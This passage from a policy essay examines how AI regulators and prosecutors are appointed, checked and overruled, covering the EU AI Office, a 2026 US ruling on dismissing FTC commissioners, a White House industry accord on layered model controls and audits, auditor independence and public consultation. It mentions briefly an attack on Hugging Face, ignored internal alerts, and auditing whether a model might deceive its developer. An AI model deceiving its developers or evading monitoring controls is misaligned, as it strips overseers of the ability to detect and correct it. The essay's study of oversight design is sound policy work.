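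Explaining a decision not to prosecute can be unfair to people who will never have a trial where they can defend themselves. In July 2016 James Comey, then the FBI's director, said he would not recommend charges over Hillary Clinton's private email server, but called her and her colleagues "extremely careless" with classified information. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised him for condemning the conduct of people the department was not charging. An AI regulator could reduce this unfairness by leaving employees' names out of its statement about a company and describing the evidence without passing moral judgement.

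Prosecutors' statements about one case can also influence others. If federal prosecutors announced that they had found no intent at OpenAI, the company's lawyers would quote them in California's civil suit, even though intent matters less there. Prosecutors could confirm when they close a case but wait to publish their full reasons until related trials end. They should set the publication date in advance, because related lawsuits against a large company may never stop.

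Openness may lower trust even when officials have done nothing wrong. *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, de Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, brings together five experiments and concludes that transparency can have a negative effect when a decision involves life and death. An AI regulator might face this problem if it had to explain why it had allowed a useful medical model on the market despite a small risk that someone would use it to make a weapon. Publishing a justification rather than every calculation might limit the loss of trust.

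Openness can also lower trust by revealing a real fault. The research on audits embarrassed the US tax agency, which had insisted it did not consider race. But in September 2023, less than a year after the findings appeared, the agency announced it would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people claiming the earned income tax credit.

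## Who appoints, checks and overrules the enforcer

A regulator can publish a careful explanation for dropping the clinic's complaint even if the real reason is that a minister wanted a trade deal. Whether officials can resist such pressure depends largely on who can dismiss them. Their resistance matters less if someone else can act when they give in.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The 27 commissioners normally decide on large fines together, and they also negotiate trade agreements for the EU. The treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. But one commissioner's investigation of an American AI company, such as those planned into OpenAI and Anthropic, could disrupt another's talks with Washington.

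Something similar has happened in competition policy. In September 2025 news outlets reported that the Commission had held back a fine against Google after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. The EU was then waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. A few days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Trade seems to have affected the timing but not the outcome, although a case with less press coverage might have waited much longer.

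The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no comparable clause for the AI Office, which handles the largest developers. EU data protection law is stricter than the AI Act on independence. In 2010 the Commission won a case against Germany in which the EU's top court held that even the risk of political influence over data protection authorities was unlawful. That ruling does not cover the AI Office, which would probably fail the same test.

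A separate EU agency would reduce the conflict with trade policy. However, EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can give an agency, so moving the office there might require narrowing its powers.

### The president's control of American commissions

For decades, American law gave some regulators more protection than this. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, and the commission came to have five members with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

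President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these faults. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned the 1935 decision.

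Under current law, therefore, Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss members of commissions that exercise executive power. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists some possible exceptions. The Court left open whether Congress can restrict the dismissal of judges on specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or of officials in legislative-branch agencies. In a companion case, it declined to let Trump remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continued.

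The ruling affects AI enforcement because the FTC is one of the few federal bodies that could act against a developer without proving a crime. National Law Review notes that the commission now has only two members, both from the president's party. A president could dismiss commissioners for suing a friendly company, or for refusing to sue one that, like Anthropic, had fallen out of favour.

Congress could not solve this by creating a new AI commission with members protected from dismissal, at least if the commission could sue or fine companies. It could perhaps set up an investigative office in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which could report on cases that prosecutors had dropped but could not bring any itself. The ruling changed nothing for federal prosecutors, whose independence from the White House already depended mostly on custom, or for state attorneys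 general, whom the president cannot dismiss.

### What companies promised in the White House accord

Three months after the ruling, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

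1. Internal controls monitor each model and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On the day of the signing, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

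A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, follows up on the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

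Under none of the four layers do the auditor's findings go to a regulator or the public. If an auditor discovered that staff had ignored alerts like those at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July, the directors would find out, but prosecutors might not. The promises may still have some legal force, because the FTC and state attorneys general can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The FTC now answers to a president who prefers self-policing, so the states are more likely to bring such a case.

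Commercial and political pressure can both influence an arrangement like this. The companies control the pace of their own audits, and the officials who follow up on those audits serve a president who can reward or punish the companies in other ways. Anthropic signed seven months after the administration tried to drive it out of government work. It may have signed because it agreed with the measures, because it feared further punishment, or both.

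### Complaints and expert alerts in the EU

Suppose the regulator never answers the clinic. Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account when it monitors the market. But only businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office, so the clinic could write to the office but not insist on a decision.

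A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel does not need to wait for a victim to come forward, and its members understand the technology better than most complainants do.

The Commission can ignore the alert, because the act says "may" rather than "must". The Commission also selects the panel's members, and the act doesn't require it to publish alerts. Requiring the Commission to publish each alert and its response within, say, six months would make inaction easier to see without forcing it to open a weak case.

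### Asking a court to review inaction

American courts seldom review a regulator's decision not to act. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. It reasoned that an agency is better placed than a court to weigh a case against the agency's other work, that inaction does not coerce anyone, and that the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to charge.

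Despite the presumption, a court can step in if the law gives it a standard for judging when the agency must act. The Supreme Court also left open the possibility of review when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. The clinic would therefore probably lose a suit over one dropped complaint, but it would have a better argument if the FTC announced that it would never pursue AI developers.

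Even then the clinic would have to show standing, meaning an injury of its own that the court could remedy. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out Texas and Louisiana's challenge to federal priorities for immigration arrests because the states lacked standing. Legislators can make review easier by imposing specific duties. If a law said the regulator "shall" decide on every reported intrusion within 90 days, a court could order it to decide, though not to impose a penalty.

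The EU's counterpart is the action for failure to act, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The clinic would first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission had not stated its position within two months, the clinic would have two more months to sue. But the Commission could end the matter by refusing in writing, because a written refusal counts as a position.

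Private parties must also generally show that the Commission failed to take a binding decision addressed to them, but the clinic wants a decision against someone else. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a Belgian banana trader tried to make the Commission take France to court. The judges rejected the trader's case because the Commission was free to decide whether to proceed.

Competition law gives complainants more protection. Under the 1992 judgment *Automec II*, the Commission does not have to investigate every complaint, but it must examine the facts carefully and give reasons if it rejects one. The complainant can challenge those reasons in court. A business that builds on an AI model might win similar treatment, but the Commission's powers to enforce the AI rules are so new that courts have had little chance to decide. The clinic could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise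 how the Commission handled a complaint but cannot overrule the Commission.

### Private lawsuits and other enforcers

A victim who sues doesn't need the regulator's permission, and an American court can order the company to hand over internal documents. The main obstacle is the cost, which helped persuade Hugging Face not to sue. The law can also block a victim's claim. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and a private claim under the federal hacking act requires intentional access. New EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 cover software, but only individuals can claim under them, so the clinic could not.

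American environmental law offers a broader model. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A similar clause in AI law would give the regulator a reason to act before someone else did, but it would also let a regulator friendly to a company protect it by bringing a weak case that blocked a stronger private one.

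Another authority may also take up a case that the first one ignores. Suppose three authorities would each pursue a serious breach 40% of the time, and their decisions were independent. The chance that at least one would act is:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

That is almost twice the chance with a single authority. But the gain disappears if all three fail for the same reason, such as a company's refusal to hand over its logs. Overlap also makes mistakes more likely. If each authority had a 10% chance of bringing an unjustified case, the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A company that is unpopular everywhere could face several investigations of the same minor breach.

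California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the advantage of overlapping state and federal enforcement, since federal prosecutors had announced no case. But state attorneys general face their own pressures. Voters elect them in 43 states, so they may want publicity or campaign donations. The federal government can also try to weaken the laws they enforce. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

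### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these enforcers need evidence, which an outside auditor with access to a company's records could supply. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

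Desai's firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in rules that favour established auditors. Another auditor argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. They may still be right, because a company that mainly wants a clean report has little reason to pay extra for a thorough one.

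AI evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers take part in audits voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about losing access to the next model. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited their access and had the final say over publication.

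Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine more of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A clean report at the first level would therefore mean much less than many readers might assume. Skilled auditors are also scarce, since probably only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

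#### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had probably taken none.

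For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent experts rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, and in the second year the auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered most. Another part of the study raised government inspections at some plants from about two to four a year. Those plants received more citations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the threat of a penalty was still too remote. If so, even honest audits under the accord may change little, because a bad result carries no penalty.

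#### Company accounts in South Korea

South Korea's financial regulator has long appointed auditors for certain companies, which still pay the fees, and the evidence on whether this improves audits is mixed. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found that companies with appointed auditors made less use of discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift profits between years. But Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without an appointed auditor and found no improvement on any of several measures. Comparing each company with itself is more convincing in one respect, because companies that get an appointed auditor may differ from those that do not.

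A wider reform lets companies choose their auditor for six years, after which the regulator chooses for three. Kim and Kim associate this system with better financial reporting. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found instead that audit quality fell on average after the regulator's choice took effect, but improved at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. A new auditor has to learn the business from scratch, so a change may be worthwhile only when the company and its old auditor have become too comfortable with each other.

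Making auditors more independent was also expensive. Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* cites an industry survey in which the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022. The reforms also set standard hours for audits, so the appointments account for only part of the increase.

#### Auditors for AI companies

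The two countries' results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the company is not enough. An AI regulator would do better to copy the whole Gujarat package. It could collect a levy from the largest developers, pay auditors a fixed fee, assign them by lottery from an accredited list, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues consider levies and payment by insurers or regulators, but recommend no particular model because the evidence is limited. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

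AI audits are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke. A second team can repeat a smoke measurement, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An accuracy bonus would therefore work best for narrow questions, such as whether a company's logs are complete.

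Whoever assigns the auditors also gains power over the companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. If the White House task force approved auditors, it could exclude groups whose politics it disliked or send the strictest auditor to a company out of favour. Assigning auditors by lottery would prevent only the second abuse, because somebody would still have to decide which auditors were eligible.

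### Giving the public a say

Members of the public have no voice in AI enforcement. One way to give them a voice is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. An assembly could sensibly advise a regulator on how much weight to give harm, intent and company size when choosing cases, but it would be a poor judge of whether OpenAI broke the law.

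The effect of an assembly depends partly on what happens to its advice. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional restrictions on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters approved the change. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

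The French reaction fits research by the psychologist Robert Folger. In experiments in the late 1970s, he and his colleagues found that having a say usually made people see a result as fairer. But it could make them more dissatisfied if the result was bad and they learned that others also thought it unfair. Psychologists call this the *frustration effect*. People following AI enforcement could easily find others who shared their anger, so a regulator that asked for their views and then ignored them might leave them more dissatisfied than one that never asked.

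In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Robert MacCoun describes the opposite danger, that an authority can use a hearing to win people's trust while giving them no influence, because people value a hearing for its own sake. The undergraduates who valued a say even in decisions they could ignore show how this might work.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on *losers' consent*, the willingness of people who don't get their preferred outcome to accept it as legitimate. The researchers recruited 181 people online and varied whether participants gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system and whether they saw an interactive display of other people's views.

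The policy proposals concerned the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic workers. The display charted each interviewee by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support a proposal. Participants could open individual profiles, hear recordings of people describing their experiences, and guess how each person would vote. They then saw the majority vote and the resulting decision.

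Participants who used the display found the decisions more legitimate, reported more trust and understood others' perspectives better. They were not consistently more curious about, or more willing to engage with, people who disagreed with them. The sample was small, with about 45 people for each combination of interview and display, and the decisions had no real consequences.

Every participant saw decisions go against their stated preferences, which would have been hard to ensure without fixing the results. If the researchers did fix them, the display made people trust a process in which their votes did not count. That was reasonable in a study of losers' consent, but a regulator that did the same would be doing what MacCoun warned against.

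The display may still be useful to an AI regulator with a real decision to make. Fulay and colleagues note that assemblies often have only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while their system completed more than 90 interviews in two days. The system could let far more people hear how a start-up owner and a hacking victim see the same enforcement policy.

A regulator can reduce both risks by saying beforehand which decisions the public can change, and by answering each recommendation in writing. Researchers could also test whether trust is deserved by telling some people about a consultation that changed an enforcement policy and others about one that changed nothing. If both groups trusted the regulator equally, their trust would be a poor sign of how well it listens.

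### Independence and democratic control

Protecting enforcers from politicians also protects them from voters. In the Slaughter case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". If a commission spares powerful companies for years, voters need some way to change its leadership. An official whom nobody can dismiss may also become too close to the industry.

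Public authority is still needed when auditors handle oversight. Abiri argues that a body like Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions much as a court would, can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify the company having that power. Similarly, an excellent auditor could establish whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules, but not whether those rules were strict enough for everyone else.

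A British example suggests that it helps to separate political leadership from decisions on cases. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they wanted the agency to do more for economic growth. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business, and the authority was then investigating cloud computing, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers. The independent panel running that investigation recommended in July that the authority consider using special powers over Amazon and Microsoft. The change of chair did not stop the panel, though ministers could still influence whether the authority followed its advice.

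Germany lets politicians overrule an enforcer openly. If the competition authority blocks a merger, the economy minister can approve it on public-interest grounds after an independent commission has given its opinion. In 2016 the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, approved a supermarket merger against the commission's advice. The commission's chairman resigned in protest, and a court suspended the approval, partly over doubts about Gabriel's impartiality. The procedure did not prevent a questionable decision, but the public could see that the minister had made it.

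The most defensible way to divide AI enforcement is probably for elected politicians to set priorities and budgets in public and for officials to decide individual cases. A politician who overrules an official should have to do so in writing. The EU could adopt most of this by binding European commissioners to a published procedure. In the United States, Congress can no longer protect agency commissioners from dismissal, but it could probably require them to record any contact with the White House about a particular company, which would make favours harder to hide.

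| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer separate from politicians | Officials drop a case to please a minister or protect trade talks | Individual cases, such as the British cloud inquiry | Less answerable to voters, and unavailable for US commissions with executive power |
| Voluntary audits under the White House accord | Nobody outside the company checks its controls | None yet | Companies choose the auditor, and no penalty follows |
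| Complaints and expert alerts | The regulator overlooks a breach | Little, since the EU system is new | The Commission can decline to act |
| Court review of inaction | The regulator ignores a legal duty | Case law, which mostly favours the regulator | Courts rarely interfere with enforcement choices |
| Private lawsuits | Public authorities leave a victim without a remedy | Long use in American environmental law | Cost, and limits on who can sue |
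| Several enforcers | One authority is captured or short of staff | California's suit against OpenAI | Shared lack of evidence, or excessive action against an unpopular firm |
| Assigned auditors with central pay and rechecks | Auditors please the company that pays them | Strong in Duflo and colleagues, mixed in Korea, where companies still paid | Few qualified auditors, and political control of the list |
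| Citizens' assemblies and similar tools | The public has no voice in priorities | Mixed national cases and a small experiment by Fulay and colleagues | Resentment if officials ignore the advice, or undeserved trust if nobody notices |
| Political override in writing | Politicians interfere in secret | The German merger procedure | A bad decision can still go ahead |
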